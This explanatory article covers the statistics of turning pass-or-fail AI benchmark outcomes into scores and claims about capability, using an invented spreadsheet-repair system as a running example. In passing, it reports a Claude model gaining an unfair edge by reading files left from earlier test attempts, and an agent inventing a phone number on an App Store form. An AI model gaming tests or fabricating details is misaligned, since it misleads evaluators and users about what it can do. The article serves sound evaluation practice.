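# Combining pass-or-fail task results into scores of AI capability

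## Tasks, scores and demonstrations

AI developers and independent researchers measure what an AI system can do largely by giving it tasks that it either passes or fails. A task may be a mathematics problem with a known answer, or a faulty program to repair, with a set of tests to check the result. A benchmark is a fixed collection of such tasks with rules for grading them, and a system's results are usually summarized as the percentage of tasks it passed. Both customers and regulators read these percentages. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. People also share single striking examples, such as a large program that a model wrote with little help. They base claims about ability on both the percentages and the examples, and some of those claims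 go well beyond the results.

Tarn is an invented system that looks for errors in company spreadsheets. In its first week, a tester gives it a forty-sheet budget workbook in which two accountants have spent a month looking for a fault. Tarn finds the fault in nine minutes, and the tester posts the story online. Her team then writes ten workbooks with one planted fault each, and Tarn repairs seven. Half a year later, the team has a thousand such workbooks, and Tarn repairs 640. Each of these results is evidence for a different conclusion about Tarn.

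### From one attempt to a percentage

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the company that makes the Claude models, defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. A system may attempt the same task several times. After each attempt a grader, which can be a program, a person or another AI model, decides whether the attempt met the criteria. In Tarn's case the task consists of a faulty workbook and a written instruction, and the grader is a short program that recalculates the workbook and compares the totals with the correct ones. The result it records for one attempt, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, is the outcome. (Anthropic's engineers use that word for the end state of the environment, for example whether a flight reservation really exists in the database after the system has announced one. The grader turns that end state into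 the 1 or the 0.)

Real tests have the same parts. Terminal-Bench tests systems on jobs done by typing commands to a computer. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, each task is a folder with an instruction, a self-contained software environment and a test script. SWE-bench Verified uses problems that people reported in popular open-source programs, and a repair passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the ones that already worked. Pass-or-fail scoring loses a lot of detail. A repair that breaks one old test gets the same 0 as an attempt that never got started, so Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts.

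A language model by itself only produces text. To open a workbook or run a command, it needs software that supplies tools, keeps a memory of earlier steps and sets a budget of time, computing power or money. This software is called the harness, and evaluators usually call a model together with its harness an agent. A task result applies to the model and harness together. Epoch AI reports Terminal-Bench results for each combination of the two because the harness can change the result.

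The evaluator then adds up the 1s and usually divides by the number of attempts. The result is the score, which was 70% for Tarn on the ten workbooks and 64% on the thousand. Easy and hard workbooks count equally. The particular workbooks usually matter only as examples of a wider set. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) treats the questions on a test as a draw from a "question universe" and argues that the quantity of interest is the average over that whole universe, which the observed percentage estimates.

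### What can flip an outcome

Whether Tarn repairs a given workbook depends on more than its skill with spreadsheets. An unmeasured factor is anything that affects an outcome but does not appear in the record of 1s and 0s.

The most familiar source of variation is chance inside the model. A language model writes an answer piece by piece and normally picks each piece at random from a weighted list, so it can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts on SWE-bench Verified from three models in two harnesses. A score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Some variation remained even at "temperature 0", the setting that is supposed to make a model take the most likely piece every time. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists other sources of variation,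 including hardware that does not compute exactly the same thing twice and randomness in the environment.

The wording and quirks of a task can also affect results. Anthropic describes an audit of Terminal-Bench that found an instruction asking for a script without saying where to save it, although the tests checked one particular location. A capable system can fail such a task by saving the script somewhere else. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. After they repaired the tasks, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but the agents' ranking hardly changed. The defects had apparently lowered most agents' scores in a similar way, so they distort a claim like "it passes 60% of these tasks" much more than a claim about which agent is better.

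Harness and budget can matter as much. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that removing a strict cap on computing resources, with the model and harness unchanged, raised a Claude model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 6 points. One task asks for statistical model fitting. Some models begin by installing large data-analysis packages, and under a tight memory limit the attempt fails before they write any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since used the same method to recalibrate time, processor and memory limits in version 4.0.

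Graders make mistakes too. On CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. An Anthropic researcher then found several faults, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". With the faults fixed and a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%, though Anthropic does not say how much of the rise came from each change. Faults can also inflate scores. In some internal tests, Claude got an unfair advantage by reading files left over from previous attempts.

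Averaging many outcomes reduces the error from some of these factors but not others. Suppose a person steps on a bathroom scale twenty times. The reading varies a little because the person never stands quite the same way, and averaging smooths this variation out. This is random error, which shrinks in the average because it differs independently from reading to reading. But if the scale already shows two kilograms when nobody is on it, the average of even twenty thousand readings will be very precise and still two kilograms too high. This is systematic error, which many readings share and averaging doesn't remove.

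Chance in the model's sampling mostly causes random error, while a grader that rejects correctly rounded answers causes systematic error. Other factors can cause either kind. A brief memory spike that kills an occasional attempt is close to random, but a memory limit too low for a whole family of solutions makes them fail every time. Anthropic warns that attempts that fail because of a shared limit are not independent, and that running more of them does not fix the problem. A test can also be off because it measures the wrong thing. According to *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023), low validity, meaning a poor fit between a score and the meaning people give it, produces systematic error.

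Contamination, in which a model's training data includes test problems or their solutions, is usually systematic as well. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues note in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) that prominent test sets often leak into training data, either directly or as close paraphrases. If the thousand workbooks had been on a public website when Tarn's developers gathered their training data, some of the 640 passes might have come from recall. Another thousand workbooks from the same website would give much the same inflated percentage.

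### Why new abilities first appear as demonstrations

The story of the forty-sheet workbook is a demonstration, meaning one or a few chosen examples of a system doing something, reported without a success rate. New abilities usually appear in this form because no test for them exists yet. Before Tarn, nobody had much reason to write a thousand faulty workbooks, since every system would have scored near zero and the results would have revealed very little. Tests sometimes come first, and Anthropic advises teams to write them for planned abilities before their systems can pass them. It also says that teams building agents get surprisingly far at first with manual testing and intuition, and that 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures are enough for a first test.

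Cost is another reason. An experiment in which Claude agents built a compiler (a program that translates source code into instructions for a machine) cost about $20,000, according to Kapoor and colleagues, and nobody repeats that hundreds of times. Long, messy tasks also tend to need an expert to judge the result. Existing benchmarks can also become too easy to show further progress. Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, "saturates" many of its most concrete, objectively scored tests, so further improvement would barely show there. Demonstrations usually come before measurement, as they did for the model's skill at writing exploits, which are working attacks on flaws in software. Anthropic's researchers first had the model search for flaws that nobody had found before, and Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) later measured the skill itself in *Measuring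 LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*.

A demonstration can be done carefully. Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to write a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They chose the task in advance, made two practice runs without submitting an app, and logged everything. The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People stepped in five times. Kapoor and colleagues count one of these interventions as the agent's failure, because it had lost track of its login details. The logs also showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form. Most demonstrations come with far less information. The reader of Tarn's story, for example, cannot tell how many workbooks the tester had tried that week.

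### Four claims, and what each needs

People who cite a demonstration or a score are usually making one of four claims:

1. The system did it once.
2. The system does it at a stated rate on a defined set of tasks.
3. The system has the general ability.
4. The ability is new compared with earlier systems.

One genuine success is enough for the first claim. Someone has to check the result (the accountants can confirm that Tarn found the real fault), how much people helped, and whether the system could have found the answer ready-made. They also have to consider how easily a system could pass by luck, since a correct guess on a four-way multiple-choice question shows almost nothing, while a task like publishing an app can't be done by guessing. If Tarn's success with the forty-sheet workbook passes these checks, it refutes the claim that Tarn could not do such a task. Kapoor and colleagues argue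 that a single success can also serve as an early warning, because what an agent can do only under favourable conditions may soon become widespread. They add that it may be a poor guide to what a typical attempt would produce.

To support the second claim, the evaluator must count every attempt, including failures, and report which tasks were on the list and how they were chosen. The first workbook alone gives no success rate. Seven passes out of ten give only a rough one, because chance could easily have produced five or nine, so the later fall from 70% to 64% is not evidence that Tarn got worse. With a thousand unrelated workbooks, chance moves the percentage by only a few points. But the 64% is a rate for planted faults, under one harness and one budget. Faults that build up in a real firm over ten years may be harder or easier to find. Readers who want to apply the rate to other conditions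 need to know the conditions of the test, but evaluators have no settled way of reporting them. Consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge", according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments on draft guidance from NIST, the US standards institute.

The third claim is much harder to support, partly because people disagree about what it means. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability to do something if and only if it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". The paper also distinguishes competence, which is having the capability, from performance, which is showing it on a given occasion. Outcomes record performance. A competent agent may fail because a website demands proof that it is human, and an incompetent one may pass because it has seen the answer.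 "Reliably" is also vague. Tarn's 64% could mean that it repairs any given workbook about two times in three, or that it always repairs some kinds of fault and never repairs others. Repeated attempts at the same workbooks would distinguish these cases. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, conclude that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability is relying on a theory of what capability means, and should state it.

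Salaudeen and colleagues show how a claim can go beyond the evidence, using the example of a system that solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The 75% score is a measurement, "proficient at competition-level algebra" is an interpretation of it, and "human-level mathematical reasoning" is a claim about something that nobody can observe directly. They argue that the further a claim is from what the evaluator measured, the more evidence it needs. The claim that the system will also do well on textbook linear algebra goes only a little beyond the result, and a further test can check it. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief by some of the same researchers, summarizes the method as asking what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match.

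If Tarn's developers said that it "understands company accounts", testing it on ten thousand more workbooks with the same kinds of planted fault would hardly support the claim. They would need different kinds of fault, accounts that are not in spreadsheets, a check for contamination, and some evidence that high scores go with good work in a real finance department. The 640 passes are initial evidence for the claim if the thousand workbooks are varied enough, but the first success alone is almost none.

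The fourth claim also needs evidence about other systems, and none of Tarn's three results covers its predecessor. Anthropic described a "striking leap" in many of Mythos Preview's benchmark scores over its previous best model, and checking that description requires both models' results on the same tests. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen benchmarks to see whether Mythos Preview was a big jump in cyber skills, and judged it a major advance in exploit development.

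Tarn's team can do something similar by running the previous model on the forty-sheet workbook and the thousand others, with the same harness and budget. If the old model repairs 12 of the thousand, it is fair to call Tarn's ability new. If it repairs 600, the ability already existed and nobody had asked for it. The team should keep the harness fixed because a better one can look just like a better model. Anyone who saw only the 42% and the 95% on CORE-Bench would have guessed that a new model had come out in between.

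## What averaging pass-or-fail results removes, in theory

Tarn repaired 640 of the thousand workbooks. With another thousand of the same kind, it might have repaired 625 or 660. A short formula gives the size of this variation if the outcomes are independent, but underestimates it, sometimes by a large factor, if they have something in common, such as one faulty grader.

### The standard error of a percentage

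Suppose Tarn can repair a share p of all the workbooks that its team could ever write. A workbook drawn at random gives an outcome of 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, so the average outcome is p. A pass lies 1 − p above this average, and a fail lies p below it. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is therefore

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Variances of independent outcomes add up, so the number of passes among n workbooks has variance np(1 − p). Turning the count into a share divides every distance by n, and so divides the variance by n². This leaves p(1 − p)/n. Its square root is the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the value that endless sampling would give:

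standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

For p = 0.64, the standard error is about 15 percentage points with 10 workbooks, 4.8 points with 100 and 1.5 points with 1,000. The error shrinks with the square root of n, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many workbooks. Evaluators don't know p, so they use the measured score instead. They usually report a 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. For Tarn's thousand workbooks, that interval is 61% to 67%.

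*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends printing the standard error beneath every score, along with the number of questions. The calculation treats the questions as a sample from a hypothetical "question universe", but benchmark authors mostly write or collect whatever questions they can get. If these differ from the problems a user cares about, the standard error does not account for the difference.

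### Chance in the questions and chance in the attempts

A score can be off because the test happened to contain easy questions, or because the system happened to have lucky attempts. Miller separates the two. He writes the result on a question as s = x + ε, where x is the system's chance of passing that particular question and ε is the luck of one attempt. If σ² is the variance of ε on a given question, and E[σ²] is its average over all questions, then

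variance of the score = (Var(x) + E[σ²]) / n.

Var(x) measures how much the system's chance of passing differs from question to question. If Tarn has the same 64% chance of repairing every workbook, Var(x) is zero and all the variation comes from luck. If Tarn always repairs some workbooks and never repairs others, all the variation comes from which workbooks the team happened to write. The standard error from a single pass through the test is 1.5 points in both cases, but repeated attempts reduce it only in the first.

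Miller works out a case in between, in which x is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so questions range from nearly hopeless for the system to nearly certain. The variance of x is then 1/12. The luck on a question with chance x has variance x(1 − x), which averages 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The two parts add up to 1/4, the total variance for a system that passes half of its attempts.

If the system now attempts every question K times and the evaluator averages the results for each question, the second part shrinks to 1/(6K) and the first part stays as it was. On a test of 100 questions this gives:

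| Attempts per question | Variance, compared with one attempt | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.0 points |
| 2 | 2/3 | 4.1 points |
| 4 | 1/2 | 3.5 points |
| 6 | 4/9 | 3.3 points |
| Unlimited | 1/3 | 2.9 points |

Repeated attempts can thus remove at most two thirds of the variance, and four attempts already remove half. Four attempts at 100 questions take as much computing as one attempt at 400 questions, but the 400 questions would bring the standard error down to 2.5 points. Repeating makes sense mainly when new questions are expensive, for example because an expert has to write each one. It also makes sense when someone cares only about these 100 questions, because the choice of questions is then no longer a source of error and enough attempts remove all of the variance.

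Evaluators can also underestimate the standard error by counting repeated attempts as separate questions. Ten attempts at each of 100 questions produce a thousand outcomes, for which the simple formula gives a standard error of 1.6 points. In Miller's example the true figure is 3.2 points, because the test still contains only 100 questions. He recommends averaging the attempts at each question, then calculating the standard error from the 100 averages.

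On some multiple-choice tests, the model gives its answer in its first piece of text. The evaluator can then score each question by the probability that the model assigns to the correct option, which removes the luck of the attempt just as averaging unlimited attempts would. This does not work when the model reasons at length before answering.

Miller advises against another shortcut, setting the model's temperature to 0 so that it always picks its most likely answer. In a true-or-false version of his example, every question with a chance of passing above one half becomes a certain pass and every other question a certain fail. This removes luck from the result but raises Var(x) from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total variance is the same as for a single ordinary attempt and repeating can no longer reduce it. The setting can also change the average score. If the chances run evenly from 1/3 to 1, the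 average is 67% at normal temperature and 75% at temperature 0.

### Comparing two systems on the same tasks

Suppose Tarn's developers release a new version that repairs 640 of the thousand workbooks, where the old one repaired 600. Someone who sees only the two percentages has to add the variances of the two scores, which gives a standard error of 2.2 points for the 4-point difference. The 95% interval runs from just below zero to a little over 8 points, so the new version might be no better than the old one.

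The developers can estimate the difference more precisely if they have the results for each workbook. Suppose both versions repaired the same 570 workbooks and failed on the same 330, while the new version alone repaired 70 and the old version alone repaired 30. The 900 workbooks on which they agree contribute nothing to the difference, however easy or hard they are. The standard error of the per-workbook differences' average is 1.0 point, and the interval runs from about 2 to 6 points, so the same 2,000 outcomes are now fairly clear evidence that the new version is better.

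This paired comparison lowers the variance of the difference by 2Cov(x_A, x_B)/n in Miller's notation, where the covariance measures how much the two systems' chances of success rise and fall together across questions. If those chances have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, and luck within a question plays no part, pairing halves the variance. (Miller reports a reduction of a third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but his formula gives 1/6 − 1/12 = 1/12.) He calls this reduction "free" because even unrelated models tend to do badly on the same questions.

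He also shows how a comparison can mislead without it. In his example, an invented model called Dreadnought scores higher than another, Galleon, on two of three tests. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on a programming test with 164 questions and by 2.7 points on a multilingual test with 2,500, while Galleon leads by 2.5 points on a mathematics test with 5,000. In the paired analysis, only Galleon's lead is statistically significant, meaning that its 95% interval excludes zero. Dreadnought's leads are not significant, partly because the programming test is small and partly because the multilingual test repeats the same questions in several languages.

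The same reasoning gives the number of questions needed to detect a difference of a given size. Miller wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points between two models, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. If the difference between the models on a single question has a variance of 1/9, this takes about 969 independent questions. He concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000. With 198 questions and one attempt each, two models in his example would have to differ by about 13 points for the same chance of detection. With ten attempts per question, a difference of about 7.5 points would be enough.

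Pairing also cancels systematic error that affects both systems equally, but not error that affects one more than the other. The defective tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 apparently affected most agents equally, whereas a memory limit might affect only one model because of how it writes programs.

### What correlated outcomes leave behind

The formula √(p(1 − p)/n) assumes that one outcome gives no information about the next. Suppose instead that every pair of outcomes has a correlation ρ, and that each outcome has variance σ². The variance of an average of n outcomes then contains n variances and n(n − 1) terms for the pairs, all divided by n²:

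variance of the score = σ²/n + ((n − 1)/n) × ρσ².

As n grows, the first part shrinks towards zero and the second part approaches ρσ². More tasks cannot push the variance below that.

Even a weak correlation makes a large difference. Take a system that passes half of its tasks, so that σ² = 0.25, and let ρ be 0.05. Someone who learns that the system passed one task should then raise the estimated chance of a pass on another task only from 50% to 52.5%. Nobody would notice a link this weak by looking through the results, but it has the following effect on the standard error:

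| Number of tasks | Independent outcomes | Correlation of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 points | 19.0 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 12.2 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 11.3 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 points | 11.2 points |

A thousand such outcomes are about as informative as 20 independent ones. The remaining 11 points of error could arise if the wording of the instructions or the load on the servers raised or lowered the system's chance of passing every task in a run by the same amount, typically 11 points. Rerunning the whole test under new conditions would reveal this error, because the score would jump. Within a single run, however, the conditions are the same for every task, so the results look just like those of a somewhat better or worse system. A standard error calculated from that run alone therefore omits this error.

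More often, only some of the outcomes share something. Several questions may be about the same passage of text, or several workbooks may be copies of one budget with different numbers. Statisticians call such groups clusters. If the clusters are independent and each contains m questions, the variance is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what the simple formula gives, where ρ is now the correlation within a cluster. Adding clusters still reduces the error towards zero, but adding questions to existing clusters soon stops helping.

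Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which multiplies together the deviations from the average for each pair of questions in the same group and adds these products to the ordinary variance. When questions on a passage tend to go well together or badly together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. He applied both methods to results from Anthropic's models:

- On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the simple one 0.44, about three times smaller.
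- On MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems in several languages, the figures were 1.62 and 0.86 points.
- On RACE-H, another reading test, they were 0.51 and 0.46, so the grouping made little difference.

On these figures, DROP's 9,622 questions carry about as much information as 1,000 unrelated ones.

An evaluator with a limited budget can reduce error by drawing problems from more sources. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied GSM-Symbolic, a test that generates school mathematics problems by filling in templates with different details. Success on one problem strongly predicted success on others from the same template, with a ρ of about 0.74. The same model's scores varied by about 2.7 points across repeated draws of 100 problems from 100 templates, and by 9.2 points when the 100 problems came from only 10 templates. With 20 templates, going from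 5 to 10 problems per template would double the work but reduce the error by only about 2%.

The simple intervals did not reflect this. They were about as wide with 10 templates as with 100, and with 10 templates they contained the correct value only about half of the time. Clustered methods do better, but they need enough groups to compare, and there is only one group if all the tasks come from one source. Qiu proposes estimating ρ from other data, such as earlier systems' results on the same benchmark. For SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software projects, results from ten earlier systems were enough to predict, to within about 3%, how much a typical new system's score would vary, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects. The correlation within a project was also much weaker there, at about 0.03, so concentrating the tasks in a few projects did less harm.

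### The same arithmetic in psychology

Psychologists worked out the benefits of averaging more than a century ago. Spearman (1910) pointed out that errors in most physical measurements are too small to distort a correlation much, whereas psychology and sociology need to correct for them. He and the British psychologist William Brown both published the same formula for the effect of test length that year.

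The formula is about score reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores (or between AI systems' scores) that would recur on an equivalent test. Let each question have reliability r, and set the variance of its results across people to 1. Lasting differences between people account for r of this, and random error for 1 − r. When someone adds up n such questions, the lasting differences point the same way every time, so their variance grows to n²r. The random errors partly cancel, and their variance grows only to n(1 − r). The reliability of the total is therefore

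n²r / (n²r + n(1 − r)) = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

A question with a reliability of 0.1 is almost useless by itself, since 90% of the differences in its results are random. Ten such questions together have a reliability of 1/1.9, or 0.53, and a hundred have 10/10.9, or 0.92.

The idea became important in a dispute over whether people have stable personalities. In 1968 Walter Mischel pointed out that single behaviours predict each other only weakly, with correlations of about 0.1 to 0.3. Seymour Epstein responded in 1979 with studies that averaged behaviour over many occasions. Reliability rose as he added occasions, and in this line of research averages over a few days often correlate at around 0.9 with averages over a different few days. Personality questionnaires show the same pattern. An estimated 20 to 25% of people change their answer to a typical yes-or-no item within three to four weeks,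 yet total scores stay fairly stable for years.

An AI benchmark's total score can be reliable even though single outcomes flip easily, but its reliability depends on which systems are being compared. A test with a standard error of 5 points has a reliability of 0.8 for a group of systems whose true pass rates typically differ from the group's average by 10 points. For leading models whose true pass rates typically differ from their average by 2 points, the same test has a reliability of only 0.14, and most of the ranking is random.

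A total can also be very reliable and measure the wrong thing, because the formula counts every lasting difference as part of the true score, whatever its cause. Suppose a hundred workbooks, each with a reliability of 0.1, come from a public website that several rival systems saw to different degrees during training. If half of the lasting differences reflect skill at finding faults and half reflect familiarity with the website, the total still has a reliability of 0.92. But skill and familiarity each account for only 46% of the differences between the systems' totals, and the other 8% are random. With ten thousand workbooks from the same website, the random part would almost vanish, and skill and familiarity would each account for about 50%. Averaging keeps whatever the outcomes have in common, which may be an ability, a flaw in the test, or both. Psychologists who favoured aggregation warned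 that combining the wrong things can lower both reliability and validity.

### Intervals for small tests

The usual 95% interval relies on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent results follows a bell curve more and more closely as their number grows. With a thousand workbooks the approximation is very good. With ten it can fail badly. Had Tarn repaired all ten of its first workbooks, the formula would have given a standard error of √(1 × 0/10) = 0, and the interval would have run from 100% to 100%, as if ten passes proved that Tarn never fails. (The same thing happens with no passes at all, which is common in tests of dangerous abilities.)

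Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found intervals of this kind, and others that went above 100%, when they applied the usual method to real results from a 20-question test of tool use. To find out how often the method fails, they simulated tests with known true pass rates. They drew 100 true rates evenly between 0 and 1 and, for each rate, simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 tests in total. They then counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate.

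An interval labelled 95% should contain the true rate 95% of the time. On tests of 100 questions, the usual interval did so 92.5% of the time, which means it missed the true rate 1.5 times as often as it should. It did worse on smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals, which estimate the error by repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed results, also contained the true rate less often than stated. For questions in clusters, so did intervals based on the clustered standard error that Miller recommends, when the tests were small.

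For a single system and independent questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend one of two alternatives, both of which take a few lines of code. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, contains every pass rate p that would make the observed score unsurprising, using the standard error that goes with that p instead of the one that goes with the score. The Bayesian interval starts from the assumption that all pass rates are equally likely and updates it with the results. For Tarn they give:

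| Result | Usual interval | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 42–98% | 40–89% | 39–89% |
| 10 of 10 | 100–100% | 72–100% | 72–100% |
| 640 of 1,000 | 61–67% | 61–67% | 61–67% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods for clustered questions and for comparing two systems on a small test. These methods include the clusters or the pairing in the statistical model, and they can also give the probability that one system is better than the other.

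The simulation favours the Bayesian interval somewhat, because the true rates came from the same even spread that the interval assumes. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also tried cases in which the systems were mostly good or mostly bad. The Bayesian interval generally still did at least as well as the usual one, and often better. They accept the usual method for tests with thousands of independent questions, but still argue for switching because the alternatives take almost no extra effort and nobody can say in advance how many questions are enough.

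### How much a single pass proves

Intervals describe a pass rate. People who cite a demonstration usually want to know whether a system has some ability at all, and for that it matters how easily a system without the ability could have passed. This is the false-pass rate. The strength of the evidence is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = chance of a pass with the ability / chance of a pass without it.

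Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it.

On a question with four options, a system that has the ability might answer correctly 90% of the time, while one that guesses will be right 25% of the time. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.25 = 3.6. If someone thought there was a 10% chance that the system had the ability, a pass should move their odds from 1 to 9 to 3.6 to 9, which is a 29% chance. The system still probably lacks the ability.

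Guessing has practically no chance of producing a valid proof of a difficult theorem when a computer program checks each step. A system without the ability could still pass if it had seen the proof in training, or if someone had entered the theorem into the program in an easier form than intended. If these routes have a combined chance of 1 in 1,000, and a system with the ability succeeds only 30% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.3/0.001 = 300. A single pass then raises the chance that the system has the ability from 10% to 97%. A failure on the same theorem has a ratio of about 0.7 and changes that chance very little, because even a capable system fails most of the time. So one success on a hard task with a strict check can be strong evidence that a system has an ability, though it gives hardly any information about how often the system succeeds.

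Several easy tests can together provide strong evidence even if each provides little, because the likelihood ratios of independent outcomes multiply. Five passes on four-option questions have a combined ratio of 3.6⁵, or about 600, which is twice the ratio for the single proof. The product must also include failures, each of which has a ratio of 0.1/0.75, or about 0.13. Seven passes and three failures therefore give a ratio of about 19, but if the developer reported only the seven passes, a reader would calculate about 7,800.

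Unreported attempts can weaken a demonstration in the same way. Suppose a system with no skill at finding faults has a 1% chance of picking the right cell in a workbook by luck. A success on one workbook chosen in advance would then be good evidence of skill. But if the tester tried a hundred workbooks and posted the best result, a system without skill would have a 63% chance of at least one success, so the posted success would be almost no evidence of skill. A hundred attempts weaken the evidence much less when the chance of a lucky pass is one in a million, because the chance of at least one is then only about 1 in 10,000.

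Multiplying is correct only if the outcomes are independent given whether the system has the ability. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the answers to the four-option questions leaked into the training data, and that a system without the ability would then pass all of them. Such a system's chance of five straight passes rises from 0.1% to about 2.1%, and the likelihood ratio falls from about 600 to below 30. Further passes can never raise the ratio above 50, because a system without the ability always has at least a 2% chance of passing the entire series. A few new questions, written after the model's training ended, would provide more evidence than a thousand from the same source.

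## Experiments that repeat, reword and regrade the same tasks

Evaluators can measure how much outcomes depend on chance, wording or grading by giving the same systems the same tasks again. If all the conditions stay fixed, any change in the outcomes comes from chance, mostly in the model's sampling. Evaluators can also change only the harness, the grading rule or the wording of the questions to see how much that one factor matters.

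### Unstable outcomes and stable scores

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 models on 240 teamwork tasks. In each task, the model works with a few AI teammates, one of which is scripted to cause trouble, for example by pushing for an unsafe shortcut. A program checks the result, and a task counts towards a model's score only if the model can solve it alone. The paper also tests six of the models again with a setting that makes them reason for longer, which gives 24 sets of results.

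Every model took every test three times, and in about a fifth of cases the three verdicts were not all the same. In those cases the verdicts split two to one, so two runs picked at random would disagree two-thirds of the time. Across all cases, two runs of the same test by the same model gave different outcomes about 13% of the time. The scores from different runs still correlated at 0.98 or more across the 24 sets.

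Both can be true because the models differ from one another by much more than luck changes their scores. When outcomes flip this often, luck moves a model's score on a single run of the whole test by roughly 2 points. The 18 models' scores ranged from 19 to 77 and typically lay about 15 points from their average. Lasting differences between the models therefore account for roughly 15²/(15² + 2²), or 98%, of the variation in a single run's scores.

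The high correlation is thus due in large part to the weak models, and it doesn't help in choosing between the leaders. Gemini 4 Argon scored 76.6 and GPT-6 Astra 76.5, each with a 95% interval of about ±3.5 points. Even if further runs removed luck completely, the interval would still be about ±3 points, because the test would contain the same 240 tasks. Wu and colleagues would have to write new tasks to narrow it much further.

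Adding tasks also stops being useful once other errors are larger than the random error. *L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models three times on each of 1,000 language-teaching tasks, such as planning a lesson or commenting on a learner's essay. An AI judge decided whether each answer met a list of criteria, and the score is a weighted total of those pass-or-fail decisions. Claude Opus 4.7 came first with 85.5% and GPT 5.4 second with 84.1%, and the intervals extended only about 0.7 points on either side.

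Edgell and colleagues warn that these intervals cover only the error from sampling tasks, and that the gaps between the top models could be smaller than the error from the judge and the criteria. The judge's verdicts matched those of the majority of human experts on 92% of a sample of criteria. The experts often disagreed with each other, and they passed the reference answers, which other experts had approved, on only 81% of the criteria. The judge and the winner were both Claude models. Edgell and colleagues took steps to limit favouritism but have not yet fully tested for it. If the judge is slightly more likely to pass answers in the style of its own family, even ten thousand tasks would not remove that advantage. At this point an evaluator would do better to spend the money on more human grading than on more tasks.

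### Three ways to count repeated attempts

Repeated attempts have a second use, which is to show how a system's successes are distributed over the tasks. Evaluators summarize them in three ways. The mean pass rate is the average chance of passing a task on one attempt. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task passes, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k pass. For a task that a system passes with probability p, and with independent attempts,

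pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

The evaluator works these out for each task and then averages over the tasks.

Suppose Tarn, the invented system that repairs spreadsheets, has a 64% chance of repairing any given workbook. An equally fictional rival called Fen has a 98% chance with half of the workbooks and a 30% chance with the other half, so its mean pass rate is also 64%. For a single workbook that Fen finds hard, pass@5 is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. For one that it finds easy, pass@5 is practically 100%, and the average is 92%. The other values follow in the same way:

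| Attempts (k) | Tarn, pass@k | Fen, pass@k | Tarn, pass^k | Fen, pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| 2 | 87% | 75% | 41% | 53% |
| 5 | 99% | 92% | 11% | 45% |
| 20 | over 99% | over 99% | under 0.1% | 33% |

The mean pass rate alone gives no reason to choose either Tarn or Fen. A firm that recalculates every repaired workbook can try again after a failure, so it should prefer Tarn. If a firm instead sends the workbooks straight to its bank, it should prefer Fen, which is dependable on half of them, and it would do better still if it could tell in advance which half.

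Calculating pass^k from the overall average can give the wrong result. In the table, raising the 64% average to the fifth power gives 11%, which is right for Tarn but much too low for Fen.

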